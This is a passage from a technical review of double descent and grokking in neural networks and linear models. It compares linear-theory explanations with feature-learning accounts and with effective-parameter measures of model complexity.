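Olmin and Lindsten found that, over longer training, extra linear layers also change the learning speeds. In both cases, nonlinearity in training acts by changing the amount of shrinkage or the timing, and linear theory already has terms for both.

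### Features learned early and lost late

The best theoretical case for a mechanism outside linear theory comes from Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*. Their network is

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m a_i\,\sigma(w_i^\top x)$$

with each $w_i$ held at length one and both layers trained on the same $n$ examples. The label depends on the input only through one direction $u$, plus noise. They take $n$ and $d$ to infinity first and the width $m$ afterwards, keeping the ratio of examples to first-layer weights constant. To make the equations solvable, they replace the network's errors with Gaussian random functions of the same mean and covariance. The resulting curves agree well with simulations of actual two-layer networks.

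If the output weights $a_i$ start at a moderate size, training goes through three stages. In the first, the hidden units turn towards $u$, and training and test error fall together. In the second, which is long, test error stays roughly level and training error falls slowly. The third begins after a time of order $m$, when the network starts to fit the noise. Fitting the noise requires output weights of order $\sqrt m$, and as the $a_i$ grow, the hidden units turn away from $u$ until their component along it is only about $1/\sqrt m$. Training error goes to zero, and test error rises to the level of a method with fixed features. Montanari and Urbani call this stage "feature unlearning".

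In one of their examples, noise alone contributes 0.045 to the test error, and the error comes close to that in the first stage. According to their formulas, the same network with large initial output weights, which make it lazy, can't reach an error below about 0.13. The network that learned the feature and then lost it ends with an error between 0.13 and 0.15.

A fixed-feature model could also produce a U-shaped error curve, since linear models overfit when trained for too long. But it could not match the network's lowest error on this problem, and it cannot learn the relevant direction and then lose it. Losing learned features could also explain the mid-training rise in bias that Heckel and Yilmaz measured, which the linear formula can't produce. However, the error in Montanari and Urbani's network never falls a second time, so their theory offers a nonlinear cause for the rise but doesn't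 explain the second descent.

It also predicts that, at a constant ratio of examples to parameters, larger networks start to overfit later. Montanari and Urbani prove part of this without the Gaussian approximation, showing that the gap between test and training error stays small for any training time that grows more slowly than $m^{1/4}$.

### A phase transition in linear regression

In *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, Li and Goldenfeld (2026) also use dynamical mean-field theory, to solve a model of linear regression trained by stochastic gradient descent. Their account sounds like a rival to the linear one because it describes double descent as a phase transition in training and compares the second descent to superconductivity. They think their results are likely to extend to other architectures, but leave the demonstration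 to future work.

Below the threshold, a small push to the weights during training eventually dies away. Above it, a fraction $1-n/d$ of the push persists for ever, because the training inputs don't cover those directions and nothing there ever changes. Li and Goldenfeld call this fraction the model's rigidity. In the notation used so far, their excess error past the threshold, starting from random weights $w_0$, is

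$$\Big(1-\frac nd\Big)\big(\|\beta\|^2+\|w_0\|^2\big)+\sigma^2\frac{n}{d-n}$$

This is the earlier formula for large $n$ and $d$, plus an error from the initial weights. They say the rigidity makes large models generalise well by limiting how much noise the models fit. That is true of the second term, but the first term, where the rigidity appears explicitly, grows with $d$ and makes predictions worse.

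The new results describe how the error changes with training time. Exactly at the threshold, the error never settles and grows as the square root of training time, so training ten times as long makes it about three times as large. Near the threshold, the error settles in a time proportional to $1/(1-d/n)^2$, so a model 1% away takes a hundred times as long as one 10% away. This agrees with Liu and Flanigan's observation that peaks reappear when training runs far longer than usual. All of this behaviour occurs in a fixed-feature model, so it strengthens the linear account.

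### Features outside the relevant directions

Demir and Doğan (2026), in *Decomposing SGD Dynamics in Neural Networks*, study a different way that feature learning can do harm. They too use two-layer networks and labels that depend on a few input directions. Their network sees each example only once, and the labels have no noise. They split the first-layer weights into a part along the relevant directions and a remainder, which contains nearly all the weights and no information about the labels.

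The error on each example shifts many hidden units at once, in a pattern that depends on the label. These shifts accumulate, so the remainder doesn't drift at random. In a network with 1,000 inputs and about as many hidden units, the largest eigenvalue of the remainder's covariance reached about 63, while random initial weights give at most about 4. This eigenvalue is a small part of the remainder's total variance, but per hidden unit it amounts to 40% of the variance along the relevant direction. The units' irrelevant responses are therefore correlated, so they don't cancel when the second layer adds them up, and the predictions become more variable.

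In a simulation with 300 inputs and 300 hidden units, freezing the directions of the remainder gave a lower test error than training everything. A version reduced further, with 301 trainable parameters instead of 90,300, did as well as the frozen one. Demir and Doğan note that freezing also stops the remainder from growing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the correlations. Their proofs require smooth activations, but this simulation used ReLU.

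A fixed-feature model can't show this effect because its first layer stays fixed during training. Even so, the random-features model had the highest final error of all the methods compared. The study also contains no non-monotonic curve. Test error under ordinary training kept falling, though to a higher level than it might have reached, and with fresh, noise-free examples there is no interpolation threshold to cross. The effect may be part of an explanation of double descent, but it does not yet provide a mechanism.

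### From storing examples to storing features

In a toy network that researchers at the AI company Anthropic studied, one can see directly what the features are on either side of a peak. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, generated inputs with 10,000 features, each of them zero 99.9% of the time, and scaled every input to length one. The network squeezes an input into a few numbers, often just two, and tries to reconstruct it:

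$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b)$$

Two numbers can't hold 10,000 independent features. Earlier work by the same group found that such networks use superposition, meaning they represent more features than they have dimensions. They do this by giving features overlapping directions and relying on few being active at once.

With a small training set, the features looked disordered, but the training examples sat at the corners of a regular polygon. With a large training set, five features formed a pentagon and the network largely ignored the rest. At sizes in between, neither arrangement was clean, and the test loss, averaged over four training sets of each size, had a clear bump. Henighan and colleagues describe the network as memorising "data point features" when the training set is small and learning features that generalise when it is large. They also varied the number of hidden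 dimensions and found regions where a bigger model or more data made performance worse.

The polygon works as follows. Take $T$ training inputs $x_i$ that have no active features in common, place them at equal angles on a circle of radius $R$, at positions $h_i$, and set $W=\sum_i h_i x_i^\top$. For the $j$th input, $W^\top h$ then contains the correct pattern $x_j$ with weight $R^2$, its two neighbours with weight $R^2\cos(2\pi/T)$, and the others with less. A suitable negative bias subtracts the neighbours' weight from every pattern, and the ReLU sets everything below zero to zero. Only $x_j$ is left, at exactly the right size if

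$$R^2\big(1-\cos(2\pi/T)\big)=1$$

Five examples need a radius of 1.2 and 100 examples need 22.5, so memorising more examples takes larger weights. In a replication, Adam Jermyn found that the weights grew with the size of the training set and shrank rapidly once the network switched to general features. The weights of a minimum-norm regression also become large near its threshold.

Schaeffer and colleagues apply their analysis of linear regression to this study. Henighan and colleagues found it interesting that the bump appears without label noise. The linear analysis makes this expected, because misspecification is enough to produce a peak. Here the bottleneck guarantees misspecification, as Henighan and colleagues also say.

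The two kinds of feature have a counterpart in the linear formulas. The fitted weights are $X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y$ when there are fewer examples than parameters, and $(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y$ when there are more. $XX^\top$ holds the similarities between examples, and $X^\top X$ holds the correlations between features. The two matrices have the same non-zero eigenvalues, and the smallest of these is closest to zero when the numbers of examples and parameters are equal. On this reading, a model that works with examples isn't necessarily overfitting, since regression with more parameters than examples does the same and can predict well.

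The parallel with linear models is weaker for the location of the transition. The network with two hidden dimensions has 30,000 parameters, and each example has 10,000 outputs to match, so comparing these counts would put the threshold at three examples. But the messy region began at several hundred examples in the original study and at about 100 in Jermyn's replication. The ReLU causes this difference. Without it, all the outputs would lie in one plane, and the network could reproduce at most three of the polygon's examples.

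Jermyn also found that, in networks with two hidden dimensions, the general features take over once each input feature has appeared about ten times in the training set, whatever the weight decay. In the original set-up this means 10,000 examples, which is also the number of input features, so that experiment alone can't distinguish this rule from the usual linear threshold. To separate the two, Jermyn changed how rare the input features were, and the transition moved as the rule predicted. The rule was less exact with more hidden dimensions.

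The replications support the study's general findings better than its exact numbers. Jermyn's test loss peaked at up to 5,000, compared with about 1.01 in the original, and neither Jermyn nor the original team could explain the gap. Marius Hobbhahn's *More findings on memorization and double descent* reproduced part of the study with fewer and less sparse features. It also found double descent with other loss functions and with an additional ReLU.

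A fixed-feature model could produce a bump on this task, but it could not switch from storing examples to storing features, because that requires $W$ to change. The linear account also does not predict the polygon, which determines how many examples the network can memorise.

### What linear theory can say about learned features

Defenders of the linear account can argue for it without assuming lazy training, because the last layer of most networks is linear in its own weights. Whatever the earlier layers have learned, one can treat the final hidden activations as the inputs to a regression. If the linear mechanism causes the peak, these activations should have some very small singular values where the test error is highest.

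Alongside their least-squares analysis, Kuzborskij and colleagues measured the covariance of hidden activations in neural networks. They wanted to see whether its smallest non-zero eigenvalue dips at the threshold, as their derivation predicts for the inputs of a regression. This is a more direct test than comparing the shapes of error curves, but a dip satisfies only one of the three conditions for a linear peak. And since training produced the activations, a dip could be a by-product of fitting the noise rather than a cause of bad predictions. To tell these apart, one could remove the weakest directions from the activations, refit the last layer and see whether the peak goes away.

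A more general argument comes from random matrix theory. *Random Matrix Theory for Deep Learning* (Liao and Mahoney, 2026) reviews methods for replacing a large nonlinear network model with a "linear equivalent", a simpler model that gives the same value for a chosen measure, such as test error, as the number of examples and the dimensions grow together. Splitting random features into a linear part and independent noise, which explained the two peaks described by d'Ascoli and colleagues, is an example of this approach. Linear theory can therefore apply to models with nonlinear activations, because in many large random models the activation changes only a few constants.

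These methods typically model the weights as random matrices, but feature learning makes the weights depend on the data. Theorists have begun to close this gap by analysing the start of training. Bhandarkar and Hanin recount that a two-layer nonlinear network after one large gradient step is equivalent to a random-features model with a rank-one addition, and theorists can again calculate its test error. In that setting, one step already improves on random features, but Nakkiran and colleagues measured their peaks after thousands of epochs.

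## Does grokking have a linear explanation?

Some networks fit their training data quickly but predict new data well only much later. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) named this delay and gave the standard example. They trained a small Transformer on division modulo 97, where $x/y$ is the number $z$ from 0 to 96 such that $zy$ and $x$ leave the same remainder when divided by 97. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol and trained the network on half of the 9,312 possible questions. The network answered nearly all of these correctly within 1,000 steps. It did little better than chance on the other half until about step 100,000, and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

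Delays this long appear when the training set is barely large enough. On a table of permutations of five objects, with 25–30% of the entries used for training, removing another 1% raised the median time to good test accuracy by 40–50%. With much more data, training and test accuracy rose together.

### Accuracy climbs while loss rises and falls

In grokking, test accuracy stays flat and then climbs. Test loss in the same run shows epoch-wise double descent, rising from about step 100 to about step 100,000 and then falling a second time. The two curves are compatible because the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right answer. A network that guesses evenly among 97 answers has a loss of 4.6. If it becomes confident in wrong answers and gives the right one a probability of one in a million, its loss rises to 13.8, but its accuracy can barely fall because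 it was already close to zero.

Even accuracy isn't strictly monotonic. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, repeated the experiment and found a small early bump in accuracy, visible on a logarithmic scale. The network first learns that zero divided by anything is zero, which is enough to answer one question in 97. Its accuracy on the remaining test questions then drops below chance.

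Accuracy can also mislead in the other direction, by suggesting grokking that isn't there. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) looked at a network that learns to copy another network's numerical outputs. To measure its accuracy, the experimenter has to decide how close an output must be to count as correct. The training and test losses fell together, but in the same run the network appeared to grok with some thresholds and not with others, so they study loss instead.

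### A delay that comes from the threshold

A linear model can produce this kind of delay, as Levi, Beck and Bar Sinai (2023), in *Grokking in Linear Estimators*, showed. Their inputs are $d$ independent standard Gaussian variables, and a linear "teacher" with weights $\beta$ supplies noise-free labels for $n$ examples. A linear "student" with weights $w$ learns from them by gradient descent with a small step size $\eta$. If $D=w-\beta$ and $\Sigma=X^\top X/n$, then

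$$D(t)=e^{-2\eta\Sigma t}D(0),\qquad L_{\text{train}}=D^\top\Sigma D,\qquad L_{\text{test}}=\|D\|^2$$

Training loss discounts errors in directions where the training inputs vary little, and test loss doesn't. With $\|D(0)\|=1$ and large $n$ and $d$, both losses become averages over the eigenvalues $\nu$ of $\Sigma$:

$$L_{\text{train}}=\mathbb E\big[\nu e^{-4\eta\nu t}\big],\qquad L_{\text{test}}=\mathbb E\big[e^{-4\eta\nu t}\big]$$

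Differentiating the second gives $dL_{\text{test}}/dt=-4\eta L_{\text{train}}$. So test loss never rises in this model, and it falls slowly once training loss is small.

Levi and colleagues count an answer as correct if its squared error is below $\epsilon$. Since the errors are Gaussian, accuracy depends only on the loss:

$$\text{accuracy}=\operatorname{erf}\sqrt{\epsilon/2L}$$

It reaches 95% when $L$ falls to $\epsilon/4$. Late in training only the smallest eigenvalue matters, which is $(1-\sqrt\rho)^2$ for $\rho=d/n<1$, and test loss is then $1/(1-\sqrt\rho)^2$ times training loss. For very small $\epsilon$, test accuracy reaches 95% later than training accuracy by

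$$\Delta t\approx\frac{\ln\frac{1}{1-\sqrt\rho}}{2\eta(1-\sqrt\rho)^2}$$

With $\eta=0.01$, this is 41 steps for $\rho=0.1$, 716 for $\rho=0.5$ and about 56,000 for $\rho=0.9$. The delay becomes infinite at the interpolation threshold, for the same reason that the error peaks there. At a less extreme $\epsilon$ of 0.001, their late-time formulas give the following course for $\rho=0.9$:

| Step | Training loss | Test loss | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
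|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.0011 | 0.051 | 66% | 11% |
| 2,400 | 0.00025 | 0.022 | 95% | 17% |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0025 | 100% | 47% |
| 23,000 | 0.000001 | 0.00025 | 100% | 95% |

The only change in the student at step 23,000 is that its loss crosses a threshold the experimenter chose. Levi and colleagues conclude that late accuracy needn't mean the model has moved from memorising to understanding. They are right, but in their example test accuracy starts climbing immediately and test loss never rises, whereas in the original grokking experiment accuracy stayed at chance for a long time and test loss did rise.

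(They say that noise in the training labels would only add a constant to the test loss. That is true only of noise in the test labels, since noise in the training labels also changes the weights the student learns.)

### A delay that comes from the starting weights

The flat stretch also occurs in a linear model. *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026) studies ridge regression with more features than examples, noise-free labels and random starting weights. In directions that the examples don't cover, only the ridge penalty changes the weights, multiplying them by $1-\eta\lambda$ at each step. The time the model takes to fit its training data therefore hardly depends on $\lambda$, but what remains of the random starting weights keeps making its predictions on new data worse for a time proportional to $1/\lambda$.

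Their simulations use 100 examples and 1,000 Gaussian features of variance 0.001, with $\eta=1$ and a penalty of $\lambda=0.0001$. According to the formulas, training loss falls below 0.01 in fewer than 500 steps. By then test loss is about $0.9\,e^{-0.0002t}$, which takes about 22,500 steps to fall to 0.01. With a penalty one tenth as large, it would take about 225,000 steps.

Xu and colleagues prove that all three stages (early fit, long failure to generalise, eventual success) occur for any target that the fixed features can represent, given enough examples and features. They describe this as the first such proof for any model. However, the delay occurs because training has to remove what remains of poorly chosen initial weights, which would be unnecessary if the weights started at zero.

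Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, had already observed grokking in linear regression and in Gaussian processes, a probabilistic relative of fixed-feature regression. They also induced it by adding uninformative input dimensions. This fits the linear explanation, since extra dimensions give the model more weights that training can set wrongly.

### Why fixed features fail at modular arithmetic

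Both linear examples assume that the model's features can represent the answer and that training can reach a good solution. On modular addition, a network in the lazy regime doesn't satisfy the second condition.

Suppose a very wide, fully connected network receives $a$ and $b$ as arbitrary symbols. Its initial features measure the similarity of two questions only by how many symbols they share in the same position. For a question it hasn't trained on, a lazy network's score for the answer $c$ must then have the form

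$$m_c+u_c(a)+v_c(b)$$

Training makes $u_c(a)$ large if $c$ was the answer to some training question beginning with $a$. But each answer belongs to exactly one question beginning with $a$. So the right answer to a new question never appeared in training with the same $a$ or the same $b$, and it gets a lower score than answers that did. The lazy network therefore does worse than chance however long it trains. Davies and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the dip below chance in their replication.

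Networks that succeed must build other features, and Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out what these are. They took apart a one-layer Transformer that had learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the possible pairs. The network represents $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of $w_ka$ and $w_kb$, where $w_k=2\pi k/113$ and $k$ takes just five values. It combines these with the school identities for the sine and cosine of a sum, and its score for $c$ is approximately

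$$\sum_k \alpha_k\cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

Every cosine equals 1 when $c$ is the right answer. For other values of $c$, the cosines are out of phase and partly cancel. Removing the five frequencies from the output reduced performance to chance, while removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%.

Because they knew the algorithm, they could watch it form. The network memorised the training data until epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400 both losses were flat, but the network's answers to the training questions gradually came to depend more on the five frequencies. The sudden drop in test loss came between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, after the algorithm was in place, as weight decay removed the memorised solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) attributes the waves in two-layer networks to a "lottery ticket" effect, in which some of the random starting weights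 are by chance better placed than others.

### From lazy training to feature learning

Kumar and colleagues propose that a grokking network first fits its data as a lazy network would, and changes its features only later. Their main example has $D$ Gaussian inputs of variance $1/D$ and a target that is purely quadratic, $y=\frac12(\beta^\top x)^2$. The network is

$$f(x)=\frac{\alpha}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N\Big[w_i^\top x+\frac{\epsilon}{2}(w_i^\top x)^2\Big]$$

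Here $\epsilon$ sets how much of the activation is quadratic, and $\alpha$ sets how lazy the network is, since a large $\alpha$ lets tiny weight changes move the output a long way. Learning the target takes on the order of $D^2$ examples with the initial features, but only about $D$ if the network turns its hidden units towards $\beta$. Grokking should occur at training set sizes between these two, if the hidden units turn late.

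If $\bar w$ is the average of the $w_i$ and $M$ is the average of $w_iw_i^\top$, the test loss is exactly

$$\frac14\Big(\frac{\|\beta\|^2-\alpha\epsilon\,\mathrm{tr}M}{D}\Big)^2+\frac{1}{2D^2}\big\|\alpha\epsilon M-\beta\beta^\top\big\|_F^2+\frac{\alpha^2}{D}\|\bar w\|^2$$

The last term is the error from the network's linear part, which can't help fit a quadratic target. It is near zero at the start, grows while the network fits its training data, and causes most of the rise in test loss. Later the hidden units align with $\beta$, the second term and the linear part shrink, and test loss falls.

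Linear theory explains the rise as a case of misspecification, but it doesn't explain the fall, which depends on $M$ changing. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, the network becomes a fixed-feature model with a high final test loss.

Changing $\alpha$ alone lengthened or removed the delay in this network, in an image classifier and in the Transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied. This is good evidence that laziness affects the delay, but weaker evidence that every grokking network begins lazy. Kumar and colleagues report that the Transformer departs from its linearised version early in training but still groks, and they call the move from lazy training a sufficient but not necessary mechanism.

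A deep linear network can make the same transition. *Position* (2025) uses such models to argue that grokking occurs because the initial weights are too large relative to the target. Its remedies include shrinking those weights or scaling up the labels, so that the network learns features from the start.

### A jump in what the hidden units represent

Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel (2023), in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks*, derive an abrupt change in the features themselves. One of their networks learns addition modulo a prime, with noise added to each training step. Let $\Phi$ be the squared strength of a hidden unit's weights at one frequency. After very long training, the negative logarithm of the probability of $\Phi$ is proportional to

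$$\Phi-u\,a^2\,\Phi^2+\frac{\gamma}{3}\Phi^3$$

where $a$ is the share of the target still to be learned, $u$ grows as the training noise falls, and $\gamma$ is the strength of an extra penalty that they chose to keep the problem solvable. The most probable values are where this expression is lowest.

Near zero the first term dominates, so $\Phi=0$ is always a local minimum. A second minimum becomes equally deep when $ua^2=2\sqrt{\gamma/3}$. It lies at $\Phi=\sqrt{3/\gamma}$, well away from zero, so a unit has to jump there rather than drift. Physicists call this a first-order transition, like the boiling of water. Each jump reduces $a$ and so weakens the pull on the other units, so over a range of noise levels some units have jumped and others haven't.

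In their other model, which has a cubic target, networks began to learn the cubic part from 3,000 examples, where a fixed-feature model would need about 500,000. But the theory describes networks that have finished training, and the jump occurs as noise, width or the amount of data changes, not during training. The main approximation also removes the gap between training and test error. So the result shows that useful features can appear abruptly, but doesn't explain the delay in grokking.

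Researchers have not settled whether grokking in general is such a transition. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) points out that the studies that describe grokking as a transition disagree about its type, and that neither late generalisation nor a sharp reorganisation of the network implies a particular type.

### Where the accounts disagree

Both Xu and colleagues and Kumar and colleagues expect the delay to be inversely proportional to weight decay. In the ridge model, weight decay removes leftover starting weights at that rate. In the other account, it pushes the network out of the lazy regime at that rate. The observation that ten times the weight decay cuts the delay about tenfold therefore can't decide between them. Other observations can:

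| | Levi and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Kumar and colleagues | Modular arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No weight decay | still groks | never generalises | still groks | groks in some experiments |
| Test loss before the final fall | falls | falls, in the simplest case | can rise | rises |
| Features stay fixed | still groks | still groks | generalises poorly | worse than chance, by the argument above |

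The entry on weight decay needs a qualification, because some networks grok without it. The Transformers of Nanda and colleagues needed some regularisation to grok, but the million-step run of Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay. So did a two-layer network that Kumar and colleagues trained on modular addition, even though the norm of its weights grew as it learned to generalise. Failures to grok without regularisation may be due to rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic. Xu and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Prieto and colleagues that traced the failures to these errors.

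On this evidence, the linear mechanisms don't explain modular arithmetic, though they may explain other cases. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) observes that in a well-known example of grokking on handwritten digits, very large starting weights make the network's initial outputs very large. Grokking in the ridge model depends on this kind of leftover from initialisation. Xu and colleagues also found the predicted dependence on weight decay in a fully trained two-layer ReLU network, but its task was to output zero for every input, which requires no features.

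The feature-learning account fits better than the linear one but has weaker proofs. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) derives a fast phase that ends at the lazy solution and a slow phase that leads to a solution with learned features. Xu and colleagues object that this doesn't prove that the first solution predicts badly or that the second predicts well, and they know of no complete proof for the move from lazy training to feature learning. The change also looks more gradual than a clean switch between phases. *Two Speeds of Learning* finds that features improve slowly throughout training, while the last layer stays biased towards the training data until the features are good enough. This agrees with the gradual growth that Nanda and colleagues measured.

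### One cause for grokking and double descent?

Davies and colleagues argue that grokking and epoch-wise double descent are the same process. In their model a network learns several patterns, and by time $t$ pattern $i$ classifies a training example correctly with probability

$$p_i(t)=\frac{\gamma_i}{1+e^{-\alpha_i(t-b_i)}}$$

One pattern is fast and generalises well, a second is slightly slower and generalises badly, and a third is slow, generalises well and eventually dominates. If the first pattern is useful, test accuracy rises, dips and rises again, as in double descent. If it is nearly useless, test accuracy stays low until the third is learned, as in grokking. Changing only the maximum reach $\gamma_i$ of the first and third patterns turns one curve into the other.

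The model has twelve adjustable numbers (a reach, a speed, a starting time and a quality for each of three patterns), so its ability to reproduce both curves is weak evidence for it. It also predicts that grokking should appear as networks grow, if size acts like training time. In an experiment with Transformers of many widths, trained on division modulo 97 for 400,000 steps, test loss did fall, rise near the point where the networks could fit their data, and fall again. But this is ordinary model-wise double descent, which most theories would predict here.

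In image classifiers, epoch-wise double descent has mostly required wrong labels, while grokking happens even with clean ones. The example of Kumar and colleagues narrows this difference, because misspecification takes the place of label noise. The rise in test loss may well have the same cause in double descent and grokking.

The second fall is harder to explain in the same way for both double descent and grokking. In the linear theory of double descent, the slow directions exist from the start and the model only has to learn their weights, whereas on modular arithmetic the useful features have to form during training. Both fit the description "slow patterns that generalise well", but it is too broad to distinguish which is happening in a given network.

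Weight decay also seems to affect grokking and double descent differently. It speeds up grokking, but in the linear analysis of double descent it can stop a model from ever learning its slow features. Davies and colleagues speculate that in grokking it hinders memorisation. Ridge regression can show either effect, depending on what the model is slow to do. The penalty limits the growth of a weight that the model still has to learn, but it speeds up the removal of a random initial weight that the model would be better without.

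## Does the second descent depend on how model size is measured?

Double descent curves over model size usually plot error against the number of parameters. Several researchers think the second descent comes from that choice. They think error still follows the old U-shaped curve when plotted against a better measure of complexity, and that very large models look like exceptions only because counting parameters overstates their complexity. The dispute began with the experiments that gave double descent its name.

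### The experiments behind the name

Belkin and colleagues tested three kinds of model, mostly on MNIST. The first used random waves as fixed features and was fitted by least squares to 10,000 digits. Past the threshold, they used the minimum-norm solution. With 10,000 features, the model couldn't classify digits at all. Adding more features improved it until it beat the best of the small models, and the limit of infinitely many features, which can be computed directly, did better than any finite number. The norm of the weights peaked at the same number of features as the error. They proposed that larger models predict better because they can fit the data with smoother functions. In an illustration with ten data points, a fit with 40 random features had a rescaled norm of about 695, while one with 4,000 had a norm of about 159 and looked smoother.

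The second kind was the decision tree, which sorts inputs into groups called leaves and predicts the average training label in each. A tree can't have more leaves than training examples, so once a single tree fitted the data, they enlarged the model by averaging several full-sized trees, each grown with some randomness. Error peaked at the largest single tree and then dropped as they added more trees. They found a similar curve for boosting, where each new small tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. They enlarged the boosted models first by adding small trees and then by averaging several boosted models.

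The third was a two-layer network trained on 4,000 digits, with ten outputs per digit, so it had 40,000 values to fit. A network with $H$ hidden units has $795H+10$ parameters, which reaches 40,000 at about 50 hidden units. The peak appeared at this threshold.

### What else changes at the threshold

Rohin Shah objected that the learning method changes at the threshold along with the model size. This is plainly true for trees, and averaging helps whether or not the trees fit their data. If the predictions of different trees have variance $v$ and correlation $\rho$, the average of $M$ trees has variance $v(\rho+(1-\rho)/M)$. With $\rho=0.2$, the average of 20 trees has 24% of the variance of a single tree.

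Belkin and colleagues reused weights in networks below the threshold to make training error fall steadily with size, which random starts don't guarantee for small networks. They also reduced these networks' step size by 10% every 500 epochs and stopped training early if a network classified every training digit correctly. Above the threshold, they kept the step size fixed and trained networks for 6,000 epochs.

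In the Alignment Newsletter, Shah read the test loss at the threshold as about 0.55 with reused weights and 0.35 without, while training loss looked similar either way. Shah speculated that the reused units keep their old solution while the new ones memorise the digits that solution gets wrong. Without reuse, Belkin and colleagues call the double descent "still clearly discernible", though results varied much more between runs. The gap in test loss suggests that reuse produced a good part of the peak's height. Reuse can't explain double descent in general, because the 2019 experiments used the same training procedure at every width and still found peaks. Those experiments convinced Shah that the effect was real.

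The objection is weakest for the random waves, because the same method, gradient descent starting from zero, can fit models of every size. Ridge regression with a penalty that shrinks to zero can also do this, as Zhao notes for the minimum-norm case.

### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar made a stronger version of the complaint in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023). They argued that all the non-neural experiments, including the one with random waves, plot two different ways of adding parameters on a single axis.

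A tree ensemble can be enlarged by adding leaves to each tree or by adding more trees. Curth and colleagues repeated the MNIST experiment and varied each separately. With the number of trees fixed, the curve of error against leaves was U-shaped or fell and levelled off. With the number of leaves fixed, adding trees only lowered the error. The double descent appeared when they added leaves up to the maximum and then added trees. By switching at 50, 100 or 200 leaves instead, they could move the peak or remove it. Boosting behaved the same way.

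Finding two axes in linear regression takes some algebra. Suppose there are more features than examples, and write the singular value decomposition as $X=USV^\top$, keeping only the $n$ non-zero singular values. The minimum-norm weights are

$$X^\top(XX^\top)^{-1}y=VS^{-1}U^\top y$$

Suppose we replace the $d$ features with $n$ new variables, the columns of $B=XV=US$, which give each example's position along the directions in $V$. Ordinary least squares on these variables gives the weights $S^{-1}U^\top y$. A new input $x$ has coordinates $V^\top x$, so its prediction is $x^\top VS^{-1}U^\top y$, the same as before. The minimum-norm solution is therefore the same as regression on all $n$ principal components of the training inputs, provided the components are computed without subtracting the mean. Computing them doesn't require the labels.

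Up to the threshold, each new feature adds a weight to fit. Past it, the number of fitted weights stays at $n$, and additional features only change the directions those weights apply to. Curth and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping only the $k$ strongest directions. Error was U-shaped in $k$ when the number of excess features was fixed, and adding excess features at a fixed $k$ lowered it. By alternating between increasing $k$ and adding excess features, they produced a curve with several peaks, some of them in models that didn't fit their training data.

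This account is largely compatible with the linear explanation. Keeping only the $k$ strongest directions discards the smallest singular values, which is one of the interventions that Schaeffer and colleagues used to remove the peak. Curth and colleagues also found that going from 10,000 to 60,000 features substantially raised the smallest singular values, which is how the linear theory explains the second descent. The two accounts agree about the error at every size, including its rise and fall as the model gets wider, and differ over whether to call the curve an exception to the U.

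### Counting parameters on new inputs

To replace the parameter count, Curth and colleagues use the fact that all these models predict with a weighted sum of the training labels:

$$\hat f(x_0)=\sum_{i=1}^n \hat s_i(x_0)\,y_i$$

A method that averages the $k$ nearest training examples gives each of them a weight of $1/k$. The less a prediction spreads its weight over many labels, the larger the sum of the squared weights. Their effective number of parameters is $n$ times the average of that sum over a chosen set of inputs:

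$$p_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|\hat s(x_j)\|^2$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs in the set. For nearest neighbours this is $n/k$. On the training inputs, ordinary regression gives the usual parameter count, and any linear method that fits arbitrary labels exactly gives $n$, because each training input then puts all its weight on its own label. So on the training inputs the measure can't distinguish a model just past the threshold from one a hundred times larger. On new inputs it can.

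For the Gaussian regression solved earlier, the effective number of parameters on new inputs averages $nd/(n-d-1)$ below the threshold and $n^2/(d-n-1)$ above it. With 100 examples, a model with 90 parameters has an effective number of 1,000, more than ten times its actual count, so "number of parameters" is a loose name for this quantity. A model with 1,000 parameters has an effective number of about 11.

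In the MNIST experiments, the effective number of parameters on new inputs rose up to the switch between the two ways of adding parameters and never rose after it. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against this effective number, the curve turned back after the switch, towards lower complexity and lower error. The second descent then became part of a family of U-shaped curves, one for each number of trees, boosted models or excess features.

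The distinction between old and new inputs also suggests why statisticians might have missed double descent. Much early theory measured error on fresh labels for the training inputs. Every model that fits the training data exactly makes the same predictions at those inputs, so its expected squared error there is $2\sigma^2$ (noise in the old label plus noise in the new one) however large the model is, and this error cannot fall again past the threshold.

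### From trees to networks

Curth and colleagues left neural networks for later, since a network's prediction isn't obviously a weighted sum of labels. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, by the same three researchers, deals with this by linearising the network afresh at every training step instead of once at the start:

$$f_T(x)\approx f_0(x)+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta f_{t-1}(x)^\top(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$$

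With squared loss, each parameter update is a linear combination of the labels and the network's current predictions. Substituting each step into the next expresses the final prediction as a weighted sum of the labels plus a term from the starting weights. For small learning rates, this expression approximated a three-layer network on MNIST far better than a single linearisation did.

They then trained two-layer ReLU networks of increasing width to tell cats from dogs in CIFAR-10. Test error showed double descent. The effective number of parameters on the training images kept rising with width, but on the test images it fell once width passed the threshold. The two numbers also diverged during training in two examples of grokking.

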